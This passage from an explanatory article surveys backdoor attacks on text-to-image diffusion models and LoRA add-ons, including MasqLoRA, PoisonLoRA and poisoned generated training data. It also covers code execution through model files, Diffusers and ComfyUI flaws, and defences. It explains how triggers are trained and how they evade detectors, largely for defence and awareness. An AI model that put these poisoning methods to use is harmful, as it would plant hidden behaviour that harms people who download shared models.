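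The backdoor could activate too often, when a prompt contains only part of the trigger, such as a barista alone or a sunny courtyard alone. To prevent this, SemBD also trains on fragments of the trigger sentence, from single words to nearly the whole sentence, and requires the edited model to treat every fragment as the original model did. Zhai and colleagues used the same remedy for "I love diffusion", but SemBD applies it to meanings.

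The attacker also asks for several related things in one prompt, which spreads the effect over the picture. Older attacks concentrate on one object and leave a recognisable pattern in the cross-attention layers, which some detectors check for. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% on their test sets, while three leading detectors caught between 2% and 25.8% of the triggered prompts. These figures come from the researchers who designed the attack, and the detectors were designed for fixed triggers, so the results show a gap in those detectors but don't rule out a better one.

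### Do the results carry over to transformer models?

Most of these experiments used models whose denoiser is a U-Net. The text-trigger results in *VillanDiffusion*, the encoder attack and BadT2I all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Huang and colleagues also used a U-Net, as did the BadDiffusion tests, which generated images without text prompts. Nightshade's result on SDXL comes from a larger U-Net. None of these experiments measured how a backdoor would behave in FLUX or Krea 2, whose denoisers are transformers.

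Some backdoor methods are more likely than others to work on different diffusion models. The loss for a text trigger is not specific to a U-Net, and Zhai and colleagues say their attack would work on any diffusion model that takes a prompt. This is a reasonable expectation, but they tested only one model. The BadDiffusion formulas depend on a particular noise schedule, so an attacker would have to derive them again for newer models that mix image and noise differently.

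Struppek and colleagues expected other text encoders to be as vulnerable as CLIP, but said this remained to be shown. FLUX.1 complicates the question because it uses two encoders. If an attacker tampered with only one, the other would still encode the user's prompt correctly, and the image might blend what the user asked for with what the attacker intended.

Direct edits are the method least certain to work on transformer models. EvilEdit relies on layers that use a fixed table to process the prompt's numbers separately from the image. Some transformer models keep such layers, but others, including FLUX, process text and image together, so the prompt's numbers change from one layer to the next. EvilEdit's formula assumes that the trigger's numbers stay fixed, so it wouldn't apply to those models without further work.

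## How does a backdoor spread through add-ons, merged models and generated training data?

An attacker who has built a backdoor still has to get people to run it. Few users will replace a well-known base model with a stranger's checkpoint of several gigabytes, but many will try a small, free add-on, such as a LoRA, with the model they already have. Because the backdoor is in the add-on, the base model may be unmodified, and comparing it with the developer's original file will then show no difference.

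Users of LoRA sites mostly judge an add-on by its preview images, and an attacker can hide the backdoor by making those images with prompts that leave out the trigger. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also attract users by giving away a poisoned lookalike of a popular paid LoRA. To test how quickly a newcomer's copies can attract users, they uploaded harmless variants of popular LoRAs, which gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours.

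### Why poisoned examples alone mostly fail

The obvious way to backdoor a LoRA is to mix some mislabelled pictures into its training set. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (*When LoRA Betrays*, 2026) tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. They wanted an add-on that draws a car when someone types "car" and a cat when someone types "cool car". The attack success rate was 5.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

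One proposed explanation for why a backdoor is hard to train into a LoRA add-on is "semantic conflict". The add-on must learn to draw a cat for "cool car" but still draw a car for "car", even though the text encoder represents the two phrases with similar numbers. A LoRA's low-rank matrices suit broad, smooth changes, such as a new drawing style, and have little room for such a sharp exception. During training, each cat picture shifts the weights one way and each car picture shifts them back.

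Chen and colleagues had the same problem. Ordinary LoRA training on poisoned pictures had success rates of 0% to 1% in three tasks. They also adapted several older attacks to LoRAs, including VillanDiffusion and Nightshade, but none exceeded 7.4%. That figure came from a task that involved drawing a Nike logo, in which clean add-ons scored between 4.4% and 11% by chance.

Lyu and colleagues got around the conflict with a method called MasqLoRA, which changes what the trigger means to the text encoder. They add a second loss to the usual one:

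loss = (1 − s₁)² + (1 + s₂)²

Here s₁ is the similarity between the trigger's numbers and those for "cat", and s₂ is its similarity to "car". Similarity runs from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. If the trigger starts at 0.3 for "cat" and 0.8 for "car", the loss is 0.49 + 3.24, or 3.73. If training moves the two similarities to 0.95 and 0.35, the loss falls to about 1.83. The loss can't reach zero, because "cat" and "car" aren't opposites, but the backdoor can work anyway, since the denoiser can draw a cat from its existing training once the trigger has nearly the same numbers as "cat".

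Struppek and colleagues used a similar idea in 2022, when they retrained a whole text encoder. MasqLoRA instead puts the change into an add-on. It also gives the poisoned examples extra weight at the noisiest steps, when the picture's overall layout forms.

The attack success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, averaged over three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane), with 5,000 triggered pictures for each target and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Ordinary car pictures scored 31.42 on a measure of how well image and text agree, close to the 32.36 for a clean LoRA. All of these tests used the same pair of phrases, "car" and "cool car", so the result covers a narrow case. Lyu and colleagues also found that pushing the trigger too hard towards its target made plain requests for a car produce cats, which a user would notice at once.

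Backdoors in style add-ons were less reliable. The researchers hid six categories of disturbing content, including nudity and gore, in LoRAs for six art styles, with success rates from 75.1% to 88.1%. The trigger was "high-quality", a phrase many people habitually add to prompts, so ordinary users would often see the attacker's images and would probably complain soon after the add-on's release.

### PoisonLoRA

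Chen and colleagues call their own attack PoisonLoRA and describe it in a paper for CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026. It comes in two forms. Concept hijacking works on the people who download the add-on. In one scenario, the word "sportswear" puts a Nike logo in the picture, and in another the word "sexy" adds a patch showing the address of a phishing website. (The researchers made up the address.)

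Task injection benefits the attacker, or anyone who buys the secret string from them. The string acts like a password, making an otherwise normal add-on produce sexual images in one scenario and bloody images in the other. Most people who download the add-on would never see these images, but the site that hosts it would be distributing a tool for making content it prohibits. If the site offers online generation, it would also be running that tool on its own computers.

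For concept hijacking, the attacker trains a new LoRA to copy the predictions of a popular one while also learning from doctored pictures. In the researchers' tests, this took fewer than 20 pictures, 17 to 25 minutes and less than 9 gigabytes of graphics memory. For task injection, the attacker edits the cross-attention tables of an existing LoRA, much as EvilEdit does to a whole model. This took about 17 seconds and required no pictures.

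The paper's abstract gives a success rate of approximately 100% on Civitai and LibLib across four scenarios, but the detailed results are more mixed. For each scenario, Chen and colleagues poisoned five add-ons and generated 500 pictures per setting on their own computers. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the pictures, and people checked its decisions. The table gives the range across the five add-ons, with and without the activation word that calls up the advertised style.

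| Scenario | Who is meant to set it off | ASR, trigger with activation word | ASR, trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing address | Ordinary user | 86.4–97.8% | 10.8–88.6% |
| Brand logo | Ordinary user | 91.2–96.4% | 90.6–93.7% |
| Sexual images | Holder of the password | 47.8–96.6% | 84.8–99.2% |
| Bloody images | Holder of the password | 28.4–98.8% | 90.0–100% |

Ordinary users normally include the activation word, while someone with the password can leave it out. Under these intended conditions, success rates ranged from 84.8% to 100%, which is high enough for an attacker. Rates could be much lower under other conditions, so someone testing an add-on might miss the backdoor. For example, typing "sexy" without the activation word would have produced the phishing address in only about one picture in nine from the add-on that imitates the artist Artem Chebokha.

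A few Nike logos would also be weak evidence of a backdoor. DreamShaper, the base model in these tests, put a Nike logo in 13.8% of its "sportswear" pictures with no add-on loaded. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker could dismiss a logo as a random quirk of the generator.

The poisoned add-ons also produced pictures that looked as good as the originals'. In blind comparisons, people favoured the poisoned add-on's picture 40% to 60% of the time, counting a tie as half.

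### Changing the base model or the strength

A LoRA's maker can't know which base model a user will load or how strongly they will apply the add-on. Chen and colleagues show that both changes amount to the same thing mathematically. Let L stand for the LoRA's correction, the product B · A. The user's base weights differ from the attacker's by δ, and the user's strength differs by a:

(W + δ) + (α + a) · L = W + α · (L + e), where e = (δ + a · L)/α

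The right-hand side is the attacker's original setup with an error, e, added to the LoRA. If the backdoor keeps working despite small errors in the LoRA, it should also keep working when users change their base model or the strength. PoisonLoRA trains for this by finding the small error that would do the most damage at each step, applying it, and calculating the next adjustment from there.

With this preparation, the backdoor in add-ons trained on DreamShaper had success rates of 94% to 100% on three other models on Civitai and 83% to 100% on four more on LibLib. All the original add-ons were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so these tests only show that the backdoor can spread between closely related models. An add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5 wouldn't load properly on FLUX, because FLUX's layers have different sizes.

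Add-on strength made a much bigger difference. At strengths of 0.5 and 0.6, none of the five add-ons produced the phishing address in any triggered picture. At 0.8, the address appeared in 4% to 96% of triggered pictures, depending on the add-on, and at full strength it appeared in at least 98%. The brand logo was harder to suppress and still appeared in 32% to 54% of pictures at half strength.

A user who lowers the strength of a poisoned add-on may never see the phishing address, although Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can compensate by making the uploaded file stronger. Too much strength exposes the attack because the address also appears when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. At a strength of 1.5, one add-on for line drawings showed the address in 66% of pictures made from such prompts.

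At normal strength, the add-ons also produced the brand logo without its trigger more often than the paper's claim of a "near-zero" error trigger rate suggests. This happened in 8% to 24% of pictures in the tests on Civitai, depending on the sampler, and in up to 27% on LibLib.

### Merging

Many users combine several LoRAs, for example one for an oil-painting texture and one for a character, and some upload the result as a new add-on. A simple merge adds the corrections together:

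merged correction = a · L₁ + b · L₂

Here a and b set how much each add-on contributes. Adding L₂ doesn't remove anything from L₁, so the backdoor can only weaken if L₂ is strong enough to outweigh it or happens to change the same weights in the opposite direction.

Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned oil-painting LoRA with a clean one for anime-style characters. The table gives the share of pictures that showed the phishing address when the prompt contained the trigger.

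| Poisoned : clean | Trigger alone | With the poisoned add-on's activation word | With the clean add-on's activation word | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.66 | 82.8% | 98.6% | 87.6% | 98.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.0% | 97.6% | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| 1 : 1.5 | 29.4% | 75.2% | 21.8% | 72.8% |

When the clean add-on had one and a half times the weight of the poisoned one, the backdoor worked in 21.8% of pictures if the prompt included only the clean add-on's activation word, and in 72.8% if it included both activation words. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack is strongest when people use the merged add-on as intended.

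The recovery seems to come from the poisoned add-on's activation word. If the results list that add-on first, as the merge ratios do, its word alone gives 75.2%, and adding the clean add-on's word doesn't help. This makes sense because the backdoor's training captions contained the poisoned add-on's word. Someone testing a merged LoRA would therefore need the activation word of every add-on in it, including any that the uploader forgot to list.

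The sexual-content backdoor behaved differently. At the same 1:1.5 ratio it worked in 46.4% to 53.2% of pictures whichever activation words were present.

The researchers then merged a poisoned LoRA with one clean LoRA after another, for up to five rounds, and report that both the brand and the phishing attacks succeeded 100% of the time in every round. The phishing address disappears at half strength, and averaging would have halved the poisoned LoRA's strength in the first merge, so the merges most likely added the LoRAs at or near full strength. A tool that averages them might weaken the backdoor considerably, but these experiments didn't compare the two methods.

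Lyu and colleagues also loaded several backdoored add-ons at once. With four object LoRAs, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6%. With four style LoRAs, it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and ordinary pictures followed their prompts noticeably less well. A user would probably blame the poor pictures on the combination and remove some of the add-ons.

One checkpoint can also accumulate several backdoors even if the attackers don't coordinate. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which independent parties fine-tune and redistribute the same model one after another, and each may add its own backdoor.

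### What the platform test covered

Chen and colleagues uploaded poisoned LoRAs to Civitai and LibLib to see whether the sites would stop them. Neither site flagged any, and both sites' online generators ran them. Both sites look for copied models by comparing file fingerprints, which change when a model is retrained.

On Civitai, with 100 pictures per setting, the phishing attack succeeded 85% to 100% of the time across five add-ons, and the brand attack 96% to 100%. Some results were lower on LibLib, down to 77% for phishing with one sampler. The sexual and bloody scenarios were tested only locally, because testing them on either site would have broken its rules. The abstract's claim of four scenarios on two platforms therefore includes two that were not tested on the platforms.

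Chen and colleagues kept every poisoned upload private and deleted it straight after the experiment. This was responsible, but it limits what we can learn from the test. A private file gets no complaints from users, and it may not get the same review as a public one. The researchers don't claim that their add-ons would have survived a later scan or review, or a user report. They contacted both companies twice, and both acknowledged the findings without giving detailed plans to fix the problem.

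The paper repeatedly compares the backdoor's spread to that of a virus, which is also a prediction. The researchers did all the merging themselves, and no poisoned LoRA passed between members of the public.

### Backdoors in generated training data

Companies also use image generators to make training data for other systems. Suppose a firm needs software that recognises sports equipment but has only a few photographs of golf balls. It can download Stable Diffusion, generate hundreds of images with the prompt "golf ball", and train an image classifier on the real and generated images together.

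Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, examined what happens when a firm trains a classifier on pictures from a generator that an attacker has tampered with. The attacker trains the generator on golf-ball pictures that carry a faint pattern and leaves pictures of other classes unchanged. The generator then adds the pattern whenever it draws a golf ball. The firm's prompts contain nothing unusual and every picture matches its label, but the classifier learns to associate the pattern with golf balls. The attacker can later add the pattern to a picture of something else, and the classifier will often label it a golf ball.

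In this attack, the pattern is the trigger and the classifier responds to it. The attack success rate here is the share of marked test pictures that the classifier puts in the attacker's class.

The researchers first trained small generators from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures that Chou and colleagues used for BadDiffusion. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of generated and real pictures. The table compares five patterns. "Direct" means the attacker put the pattern straight into the classifier's training pictures, at a matching rate.

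| Pattern | Direct | Through a generator trained on marked pictures of the target class | Through a generator trained with half of those pictures marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 63.5% |
| U-COMBAT | 97.7% | 79.8% | 65.2% |

SIG and LC are simple patterns, and the generator reproduced them without loss when the attacker had marked every picture in the class. Narcissus and COMBAT rely on fine detail, and the generator failed to reproduce some of it. When only half of the pictures were marked, the generator drew the pattern less consistently and every result fell.

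The firm would have little reason to suspect its data, because classifiers trained with the tampered generators scored between 94.15% and 94.58% on ordinary pictures. A classifier trained with a clean generator scored about the same (94.53%), and one trained on real pictures only scored lower (93.8%).

Most firms would download a large existing model, which makes the attack harder. When Lu and colleagues simply fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures marked with COMBAT, the attack on the classifier succeeded 2.5% of the time. The model's earlier training made it resist such fine patterns. Compression also blurred them, and the denoiser tended to remove what remained as noise.

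The researchers then designed U-COMBAT, a version of the pattern that survives blurring and looks the same in every picture. They also changed the training to keep the pattern out of other classes. Without that change, the pattern appeared in everything the model drew, so it was no longer specific to golf balls, and the success rate was 0.2%. With all the changes, U-COMBAT reached 46.5%, while the simpler SIG pattern reached 63.7%.

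Those two results depended on stronger patterns at test time than those planted in the training pictures. The paper calls the increase slight, but for U-COMBAT the test pattern was two and a half times as strong. This may not matter to an attacker who can alter the picture freely, but a stronger pattern is easier to spot.

Firms with very little real data are the most likely to rely on generated pictures. In one test, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on five real photographs and 800 generated ones for each class. The generated pictures raised its accuracy on ordinary images by more than 10%, and the backdoor still worked. Two well-known defences for classifiers also failed. No Fine-Pruning setting they tried removed the backdoor while preserving accuracy, and Neural Cleanse didn't flag the classifiers as suspicious.

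A later paper, *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026), reports wider spread from one source. In its attack, called Eidolon, the attacker infects one diffusion model and takes no part in training the classifiers that later learn from its pictures. The supplementary material describes tests with Stable Diffusion on three collections of pictures and more than ten classifier designs. The classifiers learned from generated pictures plus 8% of the real ones.

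A summary on the website Papernotes says Eidolon's success rate is generally 95% to 100%. The summary also describes a generator whose marked pictures end up under the wrong label, whereas Data-Chain Backdoor keeps every label correct. If that is right, the attack with the higher figures is also easier to notice, because an employee who looked through the golf-ball folder could see pictures that don't show golf balls. The Eidolon classifiers were also trained on far fewer real pictures than those of Lu and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable. Al Nahian and colleagues propose four tests of whether an attack could cause a "pandemic" and report that only theirs passes all four, though they chose the tests themselves.

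The effect extends beyond standard datasets of everyday objects. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) also used pictures from a backdoored diffusion model to put backdoors into classifiers, including ones for traffic signs.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Much less is known about whether a backdoor survives when somebody trains the image model further. Chen and colleagues say they did not test full fine-tuning or pruning (deleting weights that seem unimportant), and Lyu and colleagues report no such test for MasqLoRA.

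PoisonLoRA worked on nearly all the base models, which community members had fine-tuned in different ways, but in every case the user loaded an intact poisoned LoRA on top of the finished model. The results therefore only hint at what happens when someone saves the LoRA into a checkpoint and trains that checkpoint further, which changes the weights that hold the backdoor. A backdoor with a rare trigger might still survive, because ordinary captions would seldom contain the trigger and few training examples would counteract the backdoor. A common trigger such as "high-quality" would appear far more often with ordinary pictures, so its backdoor might be more likely to fade.

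Distillation, in which a new model learns to copy an existing one's output, could also spread a backdoor. PoisonLoRA uses a form of distillation to build the poisoned add-on, but this doesn't show whether a backdoor would pass from a finished model to a new one. A developer who distils a backdoored generator without typing the trigger gives the new model no examples of the hidden behaviour. But if the new model starts from the old one's weights or reuses its text encoder, it could still inherit the backdoor.

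Data-Chain Backdoor comes closest to measuring this, although the new model there is a classifier. Its pattern passed from one network to another because an ordinary prompt that the firm was bound to use, "golf ball", triggered it. By the same reasoning, a model that adds a logo to everyday scenes, as in the Silent Branding attack, would be more likely to pass on its behaviour through distillation than one that responds only to a secret password.

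## Can downloading a model infect the computer that loads it?

Yes, a downloaded model can infect the computer that loads it. The download itself is rarely dangerous, but malware in the package can run when someone loads the model or runs a script that came with it. Unlike a backdoor, this malware needn't affect the images the model generates, so testing the model with prompts may not reveal it.

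### Pickle and safetensors

Weights are numbers, and a file containing only numbers can't do anything by itself. But the early Stable Diffusion checkpoints, whose names usually end in ".ckpt", were saved with pickle, a format built into Python, the programming language of most AI software. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever somebody saved. An instruction can add a number to a pile, gather the top five items into a list, or find a function by name and run it on some values.

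When Python loads a pickle file containing a model, it follows instructions to call functions that turn raw bytes into each layer's table of weights, in the right shape. But pickle itself doesn't limit which functions a file may call, so an attacker can add an instruction that calls a function for starting other programs. Python will follow that instruction during loading, before the user has typed a prompt, and the remaining instructions can still rebuild a genuine model.

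PyTorch, the library that runs most open image models, now limits by default which functions a pickle file can call when it is loaded. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has allowed only a short list of functions needed to rebuild the model's weights. Programs that use an older version or turn off this limit can still run any code the file contains.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions. The file starts with a header that gives each table's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. The loading program uses the header to locate the numbers and copies them into memory. An attacker might still find a bug in the loading program, as with any software that reads files, but an attacker using pickle doesn't need one because the format is designed to run functions.

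Safetensors does not detect or remove hidden behaviour in the weights. The café owner's watercolour add-on could be a safetensors file that is harmless to her laptop and still put a rival's logo in images of her lavender latte. Converting an old pickle checkpoint to safetensors keeps any backdoor in the weights. Whoever converts the file also has to open the pickle version, so they take the risk that later users avoid.

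Safetensors also covers only the weights. A model may come with its own Python scripts, and the program that runs it may have extensions written by strangers. Most of the incidents below involved such code, so storing the weights in safetensors wouldn't have prevented them.

### The Diffusers flaws of 2026

A model on Hugging Face is usually a folder, called a repository, that holds the weights of each network and a configuration file that lists the parts. The Diffusers library reads this file and assembles the text encoder, denoiser and decoder. Some models need steps that Diffusers doesn't include, so their developers put custom Python code in the repository.

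Diffusers guards against this with a setting called trust_remote_code, which is off by default. If loading a model requires running code from its repository, the process should stop with an error and instructions to read the code and turn the setting on only if the user trusts it.

Zaban and Shani (2026), of the security company Zafran, showed in *FaceHugger* that a malicious repository could run its code with the setting off. They traced the problem to a well-known type of mistake called "time of check to time of use", in which a program checks something and uses it later, when it may have changed.

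Diffusers ran its check while downloading the model. It then reread the configuration from the copy on disk and separately worked out which code to run. Any difference between the two steps could let unchecked code through. The flaws have three entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, each with a severity score out of 10.

| Entry | Severity | How code got past the check |
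|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The two steps worked out the name of the code file differently, so the loader ran a file that the check had ignored |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | Somebody changed the repository between the check and the rest of the download |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The code came from a second repository, or the model was already on the user's disk, and the check covered neither case |

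The first flaw was probably the worst for ordinary users, because it worked when they loaded a model in the simplest way, with a line or two of code that names a repository. The attacker didn't have to alter the configuration file, and the model still made pictures normally. The Hacker News (2026) described the flaws as affecting people who load models with custom pipelines (the extra code described above). A user who had never asked for a custom pipeline could have read that and wrongly concluded that they were safe.

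The second flaw depended on timing. In Zafran's tests the gap between the check and the rest of the download was about 0.3 seconds, and it existed only when the user didn't already have the files. Anyone who started a download after the change would get the usual error, so the attacker would have to make the change, undo it quickly and try again later. The average number of victims per attempt is roughly:

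victims per attempt = new downloads per second × 0.3

A repository with 100,000 new downloads a day gets about 1.16 per second, so each attempt would catch 0.35 users on average, or about one user every three attempts. If a repository had 200 downloads a month, an attacker would need about 43,000 attempts to catch one user. The flaw was therefore useful mainly to someone who controlled a very popular repository, such as a dishonest owner or someone who had stolen the owner's password.

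The third entry covers three variants that the GitHub user Vancir reported. In one, the user combined a model from one repository with custom code from another, and Diffusers searched only the first repository for code. In the other two, the model was already in a folder on the user's disk, so Diffusers skipped the download step, which included the check.

The flaws affect every version before 0.38.0. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the public copy of the maintainers' advisory, lists releases back to 0.0.1. The fix moved the check to the one function that all custom code must pass through before it loads. All the variants in the advisory now produce an error.

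Zafran reported the first two flaws on March 19, 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix, version 0.38.0, six weeks later. (Zaban and Shani date the release to April 30, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives May 1.) The maintainers published their advisory on May 7, and Zafran published its full technical account on July 27. Anyone still running an older version was then exposed to a publicly explained attack, though the fix had been available for nearly three months.

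Zafran counts about 7 million downloads of Diffusers a month, and The Hacker News cites more than 8.1 million for July 2026. A company's automated systems may install the same library repeatedly, so these figures don't show how many people use it.

A victim would only have had to load a model, and the attacker's code could then have taken anything that the user's account could reach, including passwords and company files. There is no sign in these accounts that it happened. MITRE's *Diffusers* (2026), the official record for the timing flaw, includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which in July knew of a proof of concept but listed no real attacks. (The break-in at Hugging Face that same month came through a malicious dataset, not through Diffusers.)

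Updating Diffusers doesn't fix vulnerabilities in the other libraries that load with it. Stable Diffusion's text encoder usually runs through Transformers, another Hugging Face library, which had similar problems in 2026. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*, an attacker could put malicious instructions in a model's configuration file that would run even with trust_remote_code off. SC Media estimates that people downloaded the affected versions 232 million times in six months, but the attack also required an optional package called "kernels", so the number of vulnerable computers would have been much lower.

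Hugging Face fixed that flaw in Transformers 5.3.0, but that version still had another one. In September, CERT/CC warned in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's code to disk before prompting the user for permission. This second flaw was much less serious because the library still prompted the user before running the code.

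### ComfyUI and its extensions

Many people load models without writing code by using ComfyUI, a program in which they connect boxes, called nodes, to build the steps that make a picture. Extensions add more nodes. *Don't Get Too Comfortable* (Onitza-Klugman, McNamara and Ward, 2024) reports more than 1,300 extensions as of December 2024.

The server side of a ComfyUI extension is Python code, and ComfyUI runs all the code in its extensions folder when it starts. Installing an extension is therefore much like installing any other program from a stranger, even if the user thinks of it as a new brush or filter.

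ComfyUI_LLMVISION was an extension that connected ComfyUI to the language models GPT-4 and Claude 3. People who installed it appear to have had their login credentials stolen in 2024, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*. NullBulge, a group that says AI-generated art harms the creative industry, claimed the attack. A message on the extension's GitHub page taunted its developer about a "weakly secured account".

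If the taunt was accurate, the attackers had taken over an existing project, so checking the developer's reputation wouldn't have helped. The extension's GitHub page then went offline, which stopped new downloads from there, but people who had already installed the extension would still have had to delete it and change their passwords.

The victims of a larger campaign in 2026 had left ComfyUI running on servers that anyone on the internet could reach. They hadn't downloaded anything from the attacker beforehand. ComfyUI has no login of its own, so the owner has to put one in front of it. Some extensions include nodes that run whatever Python code a user types into them, so a stranger can run their own code on an open server by sending it a workflow with such a node.

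Censys, a company that maps devices connected to the internet, reports in *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) that it found the attacker's tools on March 12 in a folder the attacker had left open. It counted more than 1,000 exposed ComfyUI servers, excluding decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers.

The attacker's scanner worked through a list of 105,210 cloud addresses. Censys recovered the results from about 6,400 of them:

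| What the scanner recorded | Servers |
|---|---|
| Running ComfyUI | 624 |
| Had ComfyUI-Manager, a tool that installs extensions | 359 |
| Classed as vulnerable | 214 |
| Already had a node that could run code | 80 |
| Successful attacks | 97 |

More attacks succeeded than there were servers with a suitable node, because the scanner used ComfyUI-Manager to install a malicious package when it found no such node. Even an owner who had chosen every extension carefully could therefore end up with a malicious one.

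The 97 successes come from the attacker's own log. Censys notes that the scanner ran into many decoys, so some of these may not have been real victims. But the campaign's total could be much higher, because the 97 came from a small part of the address list in a single cycle, and the scanner started a new cycle every three to four hours.

The attacker used the servers' processors and graphics cards to mine two cryptocurrencies, Monero and Conflux. The toolkit could also install software that relays other people's internet traffic through the servers, and Censys suspects the attacker planned to sell this access.

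Deleting the mining program and restarting the server didn't clear the infection. The newer version of the scanner added a fake "GPU Performance Monitor" node that downloaded the malware again every six hours. It also replaced ComfyUI's default workflow with one that reinfected the server each time it started.

Some servers in the attacker's log required a login by the time Censys checked them, perhaps because their owners had noticed the attack. The campaign was still active on April 9, when The Hacker News described a newer version of the malware that could spread to other poorly secured servers on the same network. Neither account describes a takedown, so each owner had to stop the attack on their own server.

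The problem has continued with other extensions. In November 2026, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported a flaw in ComfyUI-Easy-Use (*画像生成AI「ComfyUI」の拡張機能に欠陥 認証なしで任意のコード実行のおそれ*, 2026). The flaw affected versions 1.4.1 and earlier and could let an outsider run programs on a computer without logging in.

### A fake model at the top of the list

A popular download is not necessarily safe. In May 2026, the top trending repository on Hugging Face was malware imitating Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released in April. The real Privacy Filter finds and removes personal details in text, as The Hacker News (2026) explained in its report on the fake. It isn't an image model, but the same trick would work just as well with the name of a new image generator.

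The fake repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to download it and run one of its files. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), that file first displayed fake training output to look like a normal loading script, then quietly fetched a program that steals passwords. The attack worked only on Windows and failed without any message on Mac and Linux.

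The malware collected saved browser passwords, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, screenshots and the session cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer, a security company, reported it.

The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks both numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked computer-generated and followed one of two patterns, such as a first and last name plus three digits. The download figure mainly served to make the repository look trustworthy, and because it was probably inflated, it is very weak evidence of how many people the malware reached and even weaker evidence of how many ran it on Windows.

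Neither safetensors nor trust_remote_code would have protected the victims, because they ran the script themselves and the safeguards in Diffusers apply only when Diffusers loads the model.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with nearly the same loading script, all named after language models. In October, Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported on more fake Hugging Face repositories that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer, including a popular one that contained no model. Known cases are still few relative to the size of the hub. One scan of 3.27 million public repositories, described in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), found five rigged language models in the GGUF format.

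### Precautions when loading a model

The easiest precaution is to choose safetensors files over pickle files, since most popular image models and add-ons are now available as safetensors. If an old model exists only as a pickle file, it's best to open it in a current version of PyTorch with its loading restriction turned on, using a computer that holds nothing valuable.

The loading software also needs to be up to date, which for the flaws above means Diffusers 0.38.0 or later and a version of Transformers after 5.8.1. Users should leave trust_remote_code off unless they, or somebody they trust, have read the code. For people who couldn't update Diffusers immediately, the maintainers suggested checking a downloaded folder for unexpected Python files before loading it, but said that only the update fixed the problem completely.

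Zaban and Shani also recommend pinning, which means fetching one exact revision of a repository instead of the newest one. A pinned download gets the same files each time, so an attacker can't swap them between the check and the load. Pinning also protects people who have already approved a repository's code, because in some cases Transformers would fetch a newer version than the user had approved and run it after printing a warning.

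Pinning doesn't protect against a revision that was already malicious when it was pinned. It can also add risk if a company freezes its software along with its models. A team that froze both in early 2026 to keep its images reproducible may still be running Diffusers 0.37.1, with all of these flaws. It would be better to pin the model and keep updating the library.

Isolation limits the damage when the other precautions fail. The user runs the model on a separate machine, or in a virtual machine or container (a walled-off area of a computer), without access to passwords or important files. How much this helps depends on what the isolated area contains. Onitza-Klugman and colleagues ran their own code in a container at ComfyDeploy, a company that hosts ComfyUI, and found keys to an Amazon cloud account. After the researchers reported this, ComfyDeploy cancelled the keys and updated its containers.

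The fake Privacy Filter and the ComfyUI malware described above both had to download their main program from the attacker's servers. Allowing outgoing connections only to Hugging Face and a few other approved addresses would have blocked those downloads. ComfyUI servers also need a login to keep strangers from sending them workflows.

Deleting a malicious package may not be enough once it has run. HiddenLayer told people who had run the fake Privacy Filter on Windows to wipe the computer before logging in to anything from it, and to replace every password stored on it. Stolen session cookies can let an attacker into an account without the password or the second login step, so victims also had to treat any account they had been logged in to as compromised.

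## Is a customer safer using a hosted model than a downloaded one?

A hosted model is usually safer for the customer's own computer, because any malicious code in the model package runs on the host's machines. Hosting protects much less against backdoors. A model with a backdoor that adds a logo to its images will do so on a server as well as on a laptop, and a customer who receives only the images has fewer ways to find the cause.

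Which option is safer also depends on who runs the model. OpenAI hosted DALL-E itself and kept the weights private. A cloud company or image site can host open weights that somebody else trained, or the customer can download and run them.

| | Developer hosts its own closed model | Another company hosts open weights | Customer runs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the weights? | The developer | The host; the customer can inspect the published copy | The customer |
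| Who can change the model without notice? | The developer | The host, and sometimes whoever controls the model's page on the hub | Nobody, if the customer keeps a saved copy |
| Who can filter the pictures? | The developer, then the customer | The host, then the customer | The customer |
| Who can log prompts and pictures? | The developer and the customer | The host and the customer | The customer |
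| Who installs security updates? | The developer | The host | The customer |

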